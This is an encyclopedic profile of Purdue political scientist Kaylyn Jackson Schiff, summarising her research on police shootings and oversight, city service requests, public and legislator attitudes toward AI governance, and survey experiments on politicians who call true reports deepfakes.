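# Kaylyn Jackson Schiff: political scientist at Purdue and co-director of the Governance and Responsible AI Lab

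## Who is Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, and how did she come to co-direct an AI governance lab?

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff is a political scientist at Purdue University. She studies how citizens and governments communicate and how new technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), changes that communication. In 2022 she and Daniel Schiff, a political scientist in the same department, started the Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL), which they direct together. Purdue's *Political Science Directory* lists her as an associate professor with a second appointment in Cornerstone, a liberal arts teaching program, and lists her field as "Technology and Local Politics". Some older profile pages still list her as an assistant professor. The university's trustees approved her promotion on April 10, 2026, effective August 17, according to Purdue's *Faculty promotions and tenure approved by trustees*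 (2026).

The directory's label describes her record better than the lab's name does. Of the thirteen peer-reviewed papers on Schiff's February 2024 curriculum vitae, eight are about police shootings, requests to city halls, state legislatures and survey wording rather than AI or misinformation. She studied American local government before turning to AI, and she has mostly asked the same questions about AI that she asked about reporting apps and police review boards: who gets heard, and what makes people trust an official decision.

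### Schools, Emory and Purdue

After earning a bachelor's degree in public policy at Princeton in 2013, Schiff taught for two years at Success Academy, a charter school network in New York City, and completed a master's degree in childhood education at Fordham University in 2015. From 2015 to 2017 she was assistant director of data and assessment at the Community Education Alliance of West Philadelphia.

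She earned a master's degree in political science in 2020 and a PhD in 2022 from Emory University in Atlanta. Tom Clark and Zachary Peskowitz co-chaired her dissertation committee, which also included Adam Glynn and Pablo Montagnes. From 2018 she also belonged to Emory's Politics of Policing Lab, which Clark, Glynn and Michael Leo Owens ran. She joined Purdue in 2022 and spent the 2022–23 academic year as a postdoctoral associate at Yale's Institution for Social and Policy Studies.

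In her dissertation, *The Digital Citizen*, Schiff (2022) studied how online contact affects two old weaknesses of democratic government, low participation by citizens and limited responsiveness by officials. One of its three papers is about apps for reporting local problems. In another, she tracked the spread of online school ratings by GreatSchools, a non-governmental website, and looked for changes in attendance at school board meetings and in turnout for school board elections and tax and bond votes. For the third, she surveyed local policymakers and members of the public about the channels citizens use to send messages. She found that policymakers gave little extra weight to messages that took more effort to send, even though that effort is a sign of how much the sender cares. They responded more to people they took to be their supporters, whatever the channel.

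The American Political Science Association gave the dissertation its 2023 Leonard D. White Award for the best dissertation in public administration. In its citation, printed in Political Science Now's *Kaylyn Jackson Schiff Receives the 2023 Leonard D. White Award*, the committee singled out the finding that ratings from outside government can change behavior "both in meetings and at the ballot box".

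### Do comments get a street mended faster?

The paper on reporting apps became an article, the only one of the thirteen that Schiff wrote alone. On the platform SeeClickFix, residents report problems such as potholes to their city, and other residents can comment on the reports or follow them. In *Does collective citizen input impact government service provision?*, Schiff (2025) used requests from 100 cities to study whether comments and follows affected how cities responded. She reasoned that administrators could learn from them that a problem is real, that it is serious, and that people are watching. In her data, comments and follows doubled the probability that a city closed a request, and cities resolved requests that had them up to five days sooner on average.

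A large pothole draws both comments and a repair crew, so commented requests could have an advantage even if the comments did nothing. Schiff tried to rule this out in several ways. In the dissertation she used survival analysis, which models how long each request stays open, and matching, which compares requests that are similar in everything measured except the comments. The most persuasive check compares two cities. Thian explains in *Devil's in the details* that officials in Oakland could see the comments and follows on a request, while those in San Francisco could not. If comments were only a by-product of serious problems, commented requests should have the same advantage in both cities. Schiff found a significant extra advantage in Oakland, which suggests that officials there read the comments and acted on them.

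The evidence comes from only two cities, Oakland and San Francisco, which differ in more than their app settings. The measure of success is also the city's own record that it closed a request, which is not quite the same as fixing the street. Still, the design directly addresses the main rival explanation. If comments do move a request up the queue, reports from streets where few people use the app may wait longer. Schiff ends the dissertation by discussing what such technology means for equity.

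### How her experiments work

For the service request study, Schiff used records of what residents and cities had already done, but much of her other research is experimental. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups and show each group a different text or video. Because the groups are random, researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the material rather than to who saw it. A field experiment uses random assignment in a real setting. For example, researchers might send randomly varied emails to legislators and record who opens them or replies. This gives evidence of what people do when they do not think of themselves as respondents, though usually with less detail about why.

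Schiff and her co-authors pre-registered the policing experiments described below, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collected the data. A survey with many questions and subgroups will nearly always produce a few striking differences by chance, and pre-registration keeps researchers from later presenting those differences as what they had set out to find.

Researchers often report the size of an effect in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and dividing by it makes results from different questions comparable. In a 2025 study of police oversight, Schiff and five colleagues asked people to rate their trust in a police chief on a five-point scale. One version of a story lowered the average rating by 0.35 points. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the effect was 0.31 standard deviations. If the ratings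 followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 38th percentile. The average clearly shifted, but the two groups' ratings still overlapped heavily.

### Research on policing

Schiff published her first large body of work with the Emory lab. The best-known result from that work concerned the federal 1033 Program, through which the US Defense Department transfers surplus equipment to local police, from rifles and armored vehicles to office furniture. Two economics papers published in 2017 had reported that the transfers cut crime, and the Trump administration cited them when it restored access to items that the Obama administration had restricted. Schiff, Anna Gunderson and Elisha Cohen, then graduate students, repeated the analyses with the lab's three directors. They reported in *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal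 grants of military equipment* (2020) that they could reproduce the results with the original 2014 data, but that the effect disappeared with newer and more detailed records.

Much of the trouble came from the 2014 figures, which the government had released by county rather than by police department. Glynn explains in Emory University's *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds* (2020) that crime might fall in a county's main city while a suburban department collects the equipment, and the county totals would then make the equipment look like the cause. The old records also did not show whether an agency used, broke or returned an item after delivery. A team at the University of Michigan published similar results on the same day. The Emory paper removed the evidence that the equipment reduces crime, which undercut the justification for the policy, though it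 did not prove that the equipment has no effect.

Schiff was the last of six authors on a second Emory paper, *Are Police Racially Biased in the Decision to Shoot?* Raw counts show that American police shoot Black civilians disproportionately often, but not how much of the gap comes from bias in the decision to fire and how much from more frequent contact with police. To address this problem, Clark, Cohen and colleagues obtained records of all shootings, fatal and nonfatal, from eight local police jurisdictions for 2010 to 2017. They found that Black civilians shot by police were less likely to die than White civilians shot by police.

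The paper's interpretation is that this reflects bias against Black civilians rather than leniency, because if officers fire at them in less threatening situations, more of those shootings will be nonfatal. This reasoning gives a lower bound on p, the share of Black civilians shot who would not have been shot had they been White. Assuming the rest die at the White fatality rate, W, the Black fatality rate, B, is at least (1 − p) × W, even if none of the extra shootings are fatal. So p must be at least 1 − B/W. With invented figures, if 40% of White and 28% of Black civilians shot had died, the bound would be 1 − 0.28/0.40, or 30%.

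Clark and colleagues also estimated thirty percent from the real data, as a minimum. The estimate assumes that the two groups are comparable, but Black civilians might survive more often for some unrelated reason, such as living closer to a trauma hospital. They calculated that an unmeasured factor could erase the result only if it were at least three times as strong as any factor they had measured and affected Black fatality rates much more than Hispanic ones. This makes a rival explanation less plausible but doesn't rule one out. The paper won the Southern Political Science Association's Joseph Bernd Award for the best article in the *Journal of Politics* in 2023.

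In *Police Shooting Statistics and Public Support for Police Reforms*, Schiff, Clark and colleagues (2023) tested whether such numbers change people's minds. In 2021, they surveyed 2,575 residents of ten large US cities, who first guessed how many people their city's police had shot in 2020. The researchers then told three randomly chosen groups the true number and told a fourth group nothing. Two of the three informed groups also got details on deaths or on how many of the victims were armed. All four groups then rated five reforms, including limits on no-knock warrants and stronger powers for civilian oversight boards.

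Learning the true figures did not make people who had guessed too low more supportive of reform, or people who had guessed too high less supportive. Party and ideology predicted support far better. Of 190 pre-registered estimates, seven were statistically significant before correcting for the number of tests. To check whether chance could explain them, the team ran 100 simulations using only people who had received no information, so that any "effect" had to be chance. The simulations produced an average of 5.7 significant estimates, close to the seven in the actual results. The sample was large enough to detect effects of around 0.15 standard deviations, so the null result is some evidence that statistics alone do little to change support. Stories or images of particular shootings may well work differently, as Schiff and colleagues suggest.

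At Purdue, Schiff continued the policing research in a new group with Daniel Schiff, the political scientist Joshua McCrain of the University of Utah, and the criminologists Ian Adams and Scott Mourtgos, both now at the University of South Carolina. In 2023 the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, awarded $972,083 to McCrain, as principal investigator, and to Adams and the two Schiffs to study police leadership and accountability. *Police reform from the top down* reports an experiment the five ran on US municipal police chiefs and county sheriffs. It tested whether information about public opinion in their state would change their views on civilian review boards, in which people from outside the police examine complaints against officers.

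Kaylyn Schiff studied the public's side of the question with Bryant Moy of New York University and four others in *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025). She is first and corresponding author, but all six authors contributed equally. They gave 2,503 American adults a short account of an investigation into a fictional Officer Jones, who in different versions had sworn at someone, used a taser or fired a gun. In some versions only the police chief reached a verdict, while in others a review board also investigated and either agreed with the chief or did not.

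Adding a board did not make people on average think the investigation fairer, although it did reassure those who strongly disliked the police. Disagreement did the damage. When the board found misconduct and the chief had found none, trust in the chief fell by the 0.35 points mentioned above; when the chief found misconduct and the board did not, it fell by 0.41. Agreement brought no significant gain. Respondents also tended to back whichever side reached the verdict they preferred:

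| Who found misconduct | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 69% agreed with the board | 61% agreed with the chief |
| Chief only | 70% agreed with the chief | 66% agreed with the board |

The researchers think chiefs resist oversight partly because a board offers them little to gain and something to lose. The evidence for the loss is strong, but the absence of a gain is less certain. When a board backed a chief who had cleared the officer, the team measured a rise of 0.12 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. They had planned for 3,000 respondents but ran short of money, and a larger sample might confirm a small benefit. The study also measured first reactions to a few sentences, and only 12% of the respondents said that their own community had a board. The American Political Science Association gave the paper a Best Public Policy Paper Award in 2025,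 according to Daniel Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae*.

### GRAIL and AGORA

Schiff began publishing on AI through her work with Daniel Schiff. In 2022 they and Patrick Pierson published an article on how governments can fail the public when they adopt AI, and Daniel Schiff co-wrote all five of her papers on AI or misinformation up to early 2024. He had worked on AI ethics and policy for longer, while she brought experience with surveys, experiments and the records of local agencies.

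They founded GRAIL within Purdue's College of Liberal Arts in 2022. In Purdue University's *GRAIL researchers explore social, political implications of AI as legislation expands*, Daniel Schiff says that most academic think tanks on AI dealt with security, international relations or technical features, and that the founders wanted a place to study its social, ethical and political consequences more broadly. By 2024 the lab had more than 40 faculty members, students and affiliates from six universities, in fields from philosophy and linguistics to criminology and engineering, and about 15 projects besides its main archive. These projects covered AI in education, criminal justice, manufacturing and human resources, and included a database of political deepfakes and a hub for survey questions about AI.

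In February 2024 GRAIL joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a body of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups. Purdue University's *GRAIL joins new Department of Commerce consortium dedicated to AI safety* describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, set up the consortium to help develop measurements and standards for trustworthy AI. The lab became one of many advisers and had no regulatory role. Schiff's CV from that month also lists her on the steering committee of the Academic Alliance for AI Policy.

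The main archive is AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which GRAIL built with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It collects and organizes American laws and policies on AI at the national, state and local levels. Rules on the same subject can come from Congress, a federal agency, a state legislature or a city council, so researchers need to put the texts side by side to see how the approaches differ. Schiff has spoken publicly for AGORA as co-director of the lab.

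### Collaborators

Schiff's main co-authors fall into a few groups, by project.

| Collaborator | Connection | Work with Schiff |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Schiff | Purdue; co-director of GRAIL | AI policy and public attitudes, misinformation, civilian oversight of police |
| Tom Clark | Emory; co-chair of her dissertation committee | Police shootings, military equipment |
| Zachary Peskowitz | Co-chair of her dissertation committee | Survey design, information on school quality, the AI survey hub |
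| Natália Bueno | Co-author with both Schiffs | The "liar's dividend" experiments on politicians who call true reports fake |
| Joshua McCrain | University of Utah | Civilian oversight, an experiment on AI in policing |
| Ian Adams and Scott Mourtgos | University of South Carolina | Civilian oversight, the same experiment on AI in policing |
| Christina Walker | Graduate student at Purdue | The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, as first author of the paper that introduced it |

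## What has she found about how citizens and legislators respond to AI?

Schiff began studying AI in government as a graduate student at Emory. By then, American agencies were using automated decision systems, software that gives officials predictions or recommendations, to help decide which families to investigate for child abuse and which defendants to release before trial. Governments adopt such systems largely to save time and money. In June 2019 she, Daniel Schiff and Patrick Pierson ran a survey experiment to find out which possible drawbacks of these systems citizens mind most.

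### When an algorithm fails the public

Schiff, Schiff and Pierson took the central idea of *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence* from the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman. Public values are the principles that people broadly agree government should follow. A public value failure happens when government does not follow them, even if the program is inexpensive and efficient. The team tested three values: fairness, meaning the absence of bias that could harm vulnerable groups; transparency about how a system reaches its recommendations; and human responsiveness, meaning the flexibility and empathy that a person can offer but a machine may lack.

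They recruited 1,460 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person one of eight short texts. Half the texts described a local child welfare department that used an algorithm to predict abuse or neglect. The others described a court that used one to predict whether a detainee would miss trial. For each setting, a control group read about the algorithm alone, while three other groups also read about a failure of one of the three values. Respondents then rated the system on scales from −10 to 10. Compared with the control group, their average ratings changed as follows:

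| Failure described | Feelings about the system | Trust in its decisions | Effect on quality of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.78 | −0.41 (not significant) | −0.73 (not significant) |

The effects of bias on feelings and quality are about a third of a standard deviation, and those of poor transparency are about a fifth. The researchers had assumed that most respondents would not belong to the groups these systems affect, and they interpreted the reactions as concern for the public at large. They rank fairness first, transparency second and responsiveness third. Fairness's lead over responsiveness is more certain than its lead over transparency, which is about half a point when each estimate has a standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) of nearly 0.4.

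Conservatives initially liked the systems better than liberals did, but each failure lowered both groups' ratings by similar amounts. The team expected people to be more protective of children than of detainees, but found no significant difference. Splitting the sample this way left small groups, so the study could have missed real differences. Mechanical Turk workers also tend to be younger and more liberal than the country as a whole. Since everyone in the experiment read about an algorithm, the results can't show whether people would rather have a human official decide.

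### Who uses the AI

A second experiment varied the agency instead of the software's faults. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,198 people between November 2021 and January 2022 through the polling organization Data for Progress. Each respondent read about a law enforcement agency, either the local sheriff's office or the FBI, that was considering an AI tool. The tool either predicted where crime would occur, so the agency could send officers there, or reviewed the agency's own cases for signs of officer misconduct. In half the versions, the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. Every version mentioned critics' worries about errors and privacy.

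These three choices, with two options each, made eight versions. Respondents then answered four questions on five-point scales about whether they supported the plan, trusted the agency to use the tool responsibly, and would pay more tax or share personal data to help it.

People who read about a sheriff trusted the agency more than those who read about the FBI, by an average of 0.27 points (0.24 standard deviations). Other differences were smaller. Willingness to pay tax was 0.14 points higher for the sheriff, and willingness to share data was 0.12 points higher. About 42% of those who read about the FBI strongly opposed giving money and data, compared with 35% of those who read about a sheriff. Support for the plan itself was only 0.07 points higher for the sheriff, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and it was below the middle of the scale for both agencies (2.84 for the sheriff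 and 2.76 for the FBI).

Schiff and colleagues attribute the difference to local officials knowing the community and dealing with it more often. But a sheriff differs from the FBI in other ways too, and party seems to matter a good deal. Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, as the researchers point out, so comparing the FBI with a city police chief might give a different result.

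They had predicted that people would rather see AI used on the police than on the public. On average, respondents showed no preference. Republicans leaned toward predictive policing and Democrats toward misconduct review, but strong Democrats supported both tools more than strong Republicans did, even though Democrats felt much less warmly toward the police. One possible reason is that they trust an algorithm more than an officer's judgment. Black respondents were somewhat less supportive of predictive policing relative to misconduct review, but the difference was barely statistically significant and did not appear on the other three questions.

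An agency's admission that it was not ready made no measurable difference either. The researchers worry that people may back an agency that cannot use a tool safely and give no credit to one that can. The result also leaves governments with an awkward choice, because people trust local agencies more but federal agencies are more likely to build the expertise. However, the agency softened its admission by saying it hoped to have the resources in future, and respondents might react more strongly to news of an actual mistake. As in most such experiments, they were also judging a hypothetical plan.

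### What hundreds of surveys add

Schiff also helped to collect other people's surveys, to see how far such attitudes extend beyond single experiments. She built AI SHARE, the AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange, with Chloe Ahn, Daniel Schiff, Zachary Peskowitz and others. These four and two researchers from outside the lab, Dreksler and Law, wrote a 2025 review, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. Schiff and six others, including Dreksler and Clare, also wrote a shorter article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (2025) reports that AI SHARE then held about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, covering 2014 to 2023.

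Support for regulating AI is one of the more consistent findings. In an October 2022 survey across several countries, 71% of people disagreed that "AI regulation is not needed". Support had risen over two years from 57% to 66% in the United States and from 66% to 80% in Britain. People are less sure who should regulate AI. In 2023, 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves, but 63% of the American public thought government regulators did not understand new technology well enough. Joint regulation by government and industry was more popular than regulation by either alone.

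Many of the surveys are hard to compare. Dreksler and colleagues warn that small changes in terminology can produce very different answers, and so can changes in time frame, such as asking whether AI will take someone's job within five years or within a lifetime. They cite an American survey from October 2023 in which 49% said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% said the opposite. In another from January 2023, 46% expected equal amounts of harm and good. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but some of the difference could come from the answer choices. Dreksler and colleagues know of no comprehensive, long-running American survey that asks the same questions each time, and they call on governments and research institutions to fund one.

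Newer polls are consistent with the earlier support for regulation. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI among American adults, and a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. In an AP-NORC poll published that October, 64% said AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, so the figures cannot show how much opinion has changed. Someone can also think AI is developing too fast without favoring any particular law.

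### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Daniel Schiff ran a field experiment to test whether state legislators pay attention to messages about AI. In late 2021, working with a think tank on AI, they emailed nearly all state legislative offices, about 7,300 in total. As Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, they randomly assigned each office one of six messages, all of which included an invitation to a webinar for legislators. Some offices received a story, for example about competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received factual information with a fact sheet. Besides the invitation, a control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The messages also differed in whether they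 emphasized economic and technological competition or ethical and social effects.

An office counted as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. According to the abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, the journal article on the experiment, engagement was 28% higher than in the control group for expert information and 34% higher for stories (30% in the researchers' 2024 summary). The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so a 34% increase would raise a hypothetical control-group rate of 5% to 6.7%.

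The ethical messages drew as much engagement as the economic ones. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed AI laws. The legislatures with the fewest resources may need the information most, but they are harder for advocates to reach.

The experiment is unusually large for a study of politicians, and it records real behavior. But a legislator may click on a fact sheet out of curiosity or to prepare an argument against the sender, and the person clicking may be a member of staff. Schiff and Schiff suggest that stories help legislators "get up to speed quickly", but clicks can't show this, and the experiment didn't test what the recipients learned. It also didn't measure whether they came to support regulation, sponsored a bill or voted for one. The control message was fairly easy to outperform because it offered little about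 AI to click on.

### Will AI become a party issue?

The same email list led to a study of what legislators think and how they vote. *How New Issues Become Polarized* argues that early AI laws won votes from both parties because AI was new, so neither party owned the issue and its supporters could choose how to present it. Schiff wrote the article with Daniel Schiff and Robin Jacobson, a political scientist at the University of Puget Sound, and the journal *Policy & Internet* published it in 2026. It is probably the finished form of "The Politics of AI", a working paper listed on Schiff's 2024 CV with the same two co-authors and Matthew O'Shaughnessy.

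Their evidence includes a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. Of those who replied, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant gap between the parties, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about how to regulate. Formal government regulation was preferred by 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Asked about police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

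This last result contrasts with the policing experiment, in which Democratic members of the public supported police AI more than Republicans did. Democratic politicians may be warier than their voters, though the two surveys asked different questions. Only 129 of 7,355 offices (about 2%) took part in the legislators' survey, and a third of those were Democrats, so the Democratic percentages are based on about 43 people. The offices that responded may also be more interested in AI than most.

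For the rest of their evidence, the researchers examined hearings, speeches and votes on laws in three states:

| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to documents on tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent before an employer uses AI to review interview videos | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race from employers that rely on AI to choose whom to interview | Some Republicans opposed |
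| Colorado, 2021 | Self-testing and reporting by insurers that use AI in pricing | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition tools for police and public schools | Some Republicans in favor |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can start a partisan fight: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who lobbies for or against it, and which policy area it falls under. Idaho's bill originally required proof that the tools were free of bias. Opponents disputed that there was racial bias to correct, and the Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, shifted the argument to transparency. The amended bill passed without a dissenting vote. It also had unexpected help from the bail industry, which stood to lose business if courts used algorithms to release more defendants without bail.

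When Colorado considered the first of the two laws in 2021, insurers and business groups opposed civil rights and consumer groups, and no academics testified. For the second, in 2022, six academics supported the limits on facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed them, and the bill covered schools as well as the police. The researchers see this as an example of "subsystem shopping", their term for moving an issue into whichever area of policy offers the best chance of success. They think there are fewer opportunities to do this as AI companies lobby more effectively and legislators move from disclosure rules to stricter ones.

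The cases make the argument plausible. Idaho's bill is especially good evidence because its framing changed while its subject stayed the same. In Colorado, the subject, the witnesses and the type of rule all changed at once, so it is hard to tell which change won over the Republicans. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only laws that passed. Partisanship may have had most of its effect on bills that failed.

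The partisan divide over AI may be narrower among the public than in statehouses. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarized issue, although supporters of the two parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In the AP-NORC poll a year later, majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast. Politicians can still split over an issue on which their voters largely agree, particularly over who should regulate it and how strictly.

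### AI and democratic government

In a 2023 article for *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public, Schiff and Daniel Schiff argued that generative AI could strengthen democracy if it overcomes certain hurdles. By early 2024 they were working with Bryce Dietrich on how such tools affect political communication. The project returns to a subject from her dissertation, how much weight policymakers give to the effort behind a message. Because generative AI makes most messages easy to write, a long or polished one may reveal less about how much a citizen cares.

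None of the works cited here contains a statement of her own view on the risks from advanced AI.

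## Can politicians escape a scandal by calling true reports fake?

Deepfakes are videos, images or audio recordings made or altered with AI to appear real. They can hurt innocent politicians, but they may also help guilty ones by making it easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether that excuse works, using real scandals and invented replies. They found that politicians who called a true written report false kept more support than those who stayed silent. The same claim mostly failed against video. The *American Political Science Review* published the article online in February 2024 and in print in 2025. Natália Bueno is a political scientist at Emory, and the three authors contributed equally.

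### Where the idea comes from

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a liar gains by denying something true. Most of the harms they describe in *Deep Fakes* (2019) come instead from convincing people that something happened when it did not. To gain the dividend, a liar needs no technical skill and no fake, only an audience that knows fakes exist. Chesney and Citron concluded that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, which is a problem for media literacy campaigns.

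They later gave Donald Trump as an example in a Lawfare article written with others. In 2016 he struggled to defend his words on the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted of grabbing women. A year later he suggested the recording was fake or manipulated.

Schiff and her co-authors began thinking about the subject in 2018, when the filmmaker Jordan Peele released a deepfake of Barack Obama to warn the public about fake news (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno 2024, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*). They identified two strategies in politicians' statements, the first of which they call "informational uncertainty". In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen "fake photos" and that people should be patient. He needed only to raise doubt, not to show that any particular picture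 was false.

In "oppositional rallying", the politician blames an enemy. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his insulting remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes". He said his opponents had released them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

The researchers expected the two strategies to work on different people. Uncertainty should make listeners less sure that the scandal happened, especially independents, who have no party loyalty to guide them. Rallying should give the politician's own side a reason to stay loyal, while firm opponents might even punish him for it. The researchers also predicted that the strategies would help less against video than against text, and would lower trust in the media.

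### Five experiments

The team ran five pre-registered survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in all. They recruited respondents through the online platforms Lucid and, for Study 4, Prolific.

| Study | Date | Respondents | Form of the scandal | Politician's replies compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
| 2 | Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence and uncertainty; then silence and rallying |
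| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Uncertainty, plain denial, apology |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |

All the scandals involved offensive remarks, largely about race, ethnicity or gender. The *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* names the speakers as the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. None was in office or running for it, so the study could not sway a real vote. In a pilot, people had found the four stories similarly embarrassing and thought someone could plausibly have faked the clips.

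Suppose a Democrat takes part in Study 1 and the survey software assigns her Akin, whose comments both parties had condemned. The software randomly chooses whether she watches a clip of about ten seconds or reads a transcript of it, then gives her one of three endings. One has no reply from Akin. In another, he says the story is false and misleading because "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there", wording that Williamson quotes in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*. In the third, he says his opponents "would say anything to hurt me" and that his supporters know who is on their side. The researchers wrote both replies, which Akin never actually gave.

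She then rates, on five-point scales, how strongly she agrees that she would support, defend, vote for and donate to Akin. The researchers combine these four answers into one index of support. They also ask whether she believes the story and whether she trusts the media. At the end, they tell her about the deception.

### What a denial gains against a written report

Across the four studies that compared replies with silence, calling a written report false raised support by 0.17 standard deviations with the uncertainty reply and by 0.21 with the rallying reply. Seven of the eight separate tests were statistically significant, and the weakest result, a gain of 0.08 for the uncertainty reply in Study 2, narrowly missed significance. In Study 1, about 44% of those who saw no reply disagreed that they would support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either reply. In Study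 4, the share was 58% with no reply and about 49% with one.

These effects are large for a reply of a sentence or two. They also appeared in every partisan group, which surprised the researchers. The rallying reply raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party, even though it came close to insulting them. Independents were no more open to the uncertainty reply than members of the politician's own party were.

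An average gain can mean different things in different groups, however. The supplement gives the full spread of answers to the statement "I would support the politician", and those from Study 4 show who moved and how far:

| Respondents (written reports, Study 4) | Answer | Silence | Uncertainty | Rallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's own party | Agree | 23% | 40% | 36% |
| | Strongly disagree | 12% | 4% | 4% |
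| Independents | Agree | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| | Strongly disagree | 31% | 17% | 17% |
| Other party | Agree | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| | Strongly disagree | 72% | 55% | 59% |

The politician's own party was the only group in which many people moved to active support. Independents mostly moved from opposition to the middle of the scale, and members of the other party mostly moved from strong disagreement to ordinary disagreement. The percentages for each reply come from only about 200 people in each party and somewhat more than 300 independents, so small differences mean little. The overall pattern still matters for accountability, because a politician who calls a true report fake is unlikely to win over the other party but may keep his own voters, which is often enough to survive a scandal.

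Several features of the design could make the effect look bigger than it would be in a campaign. The reply came right after the scandal, and only one group, in Study 2, read a fact-check contradicting it. Real voters may hear the accusation for weeks before the denial. The researchers measured opinions once, so they can't say how long the gain lasts. They are also unsure what would happen with politicians who are still active. Loyal supporters might reward the claim more, or people might already know the politician too well to change their minds.

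Inattentive respondents are a less serious worry. In the four Lucid surveys, only 37% to 44% of respondents passed both attention checks, but the effects were at least as strong among those who did. In Study 4, where 96% passed, the gains on written reports were slightly larger than in Study 1.

### Why video was harder to deny

Studies 1 and 4 each tested both replies against video. Rallying in Study 4 raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but the other three tests found no significant gain. In Study 1, the gap between text and video was statistically significant, but only barely, for both replies.

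Study 4 repeated the design of Study 1, so the exception needs explaining. The researchers suggest that people had become more familiar with deepfakes. The share who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two surveys. Study 4 also took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high and an appeal against opponents may have worked better. The Prolific respondents may also have been a different kind of audience. The data don't show which explanation is right, and one significant result out of four is weak evidence of a trend.

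Schiff and colleagues acknowledge another problem with the comparison with text, which is that the two groups read slightly different denials. The politician called the written report false but called the video a deepfake, which implies that someone went to the trouble of making one. People may find the deepfake claim harder to accept whatever form the evidence takes. The experiments therefore show that calling a video a deepfake worked less well than calling a written report false, but not how much of the difference comes from the video itself. A version in which the politician called the video false or misleading, without alleging a deepfake, would help separate the effect of the video from the effect of the wording.

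Other research suggests that video has more influence than text. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, ran an experiment with 2,085 participants and found that fake videos of a scandal badly damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. The experiment tested fabricated scandals rather than denials of real ones, but it fits a worry that the three researchers raise about their own result. If people believe video so readily that a guilty politician can't dismiss real footage as fake, an innocent politician may not be able to convince them that a deepfake is fake.

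### Do people believe the denial?

The evidence is mixed on whether the gains came from some respondents no longer believing the scandal. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, the claims had no significant effect on belief. But the question in those surveys was whether respondents believed "the story about the politician". After a denial, they could have taken that to mean the original report or the whole affair, including the claim that it was false.

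In Study 5, the researchers instead quoted the politician's words and asked whether the politician "really said" them. This time the claims reduced belief, from 44% among those who saw no reply to 36% with the uncertainty reply and 35% with the rallying reply, or about 0.15 standard deviations in each case. The new question is clearly better, and the result also holds under the team's pre-registered measure of belief change, but three other studies did not find this effect.

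Among people in Study 2 who read the uncertainty reply, those who believed it were no less likely than the others to believe the scandal. Yet 42% of those who believed the reply said it had affected their support for the politician, compared with 8% of those who did not. The ambiguous question may again explain some of this. But a denial could also win support without changing anyone's view of the facts, for example by making the politician look like a fighter or like someone who shares the voter's distrust of the mainstream media.

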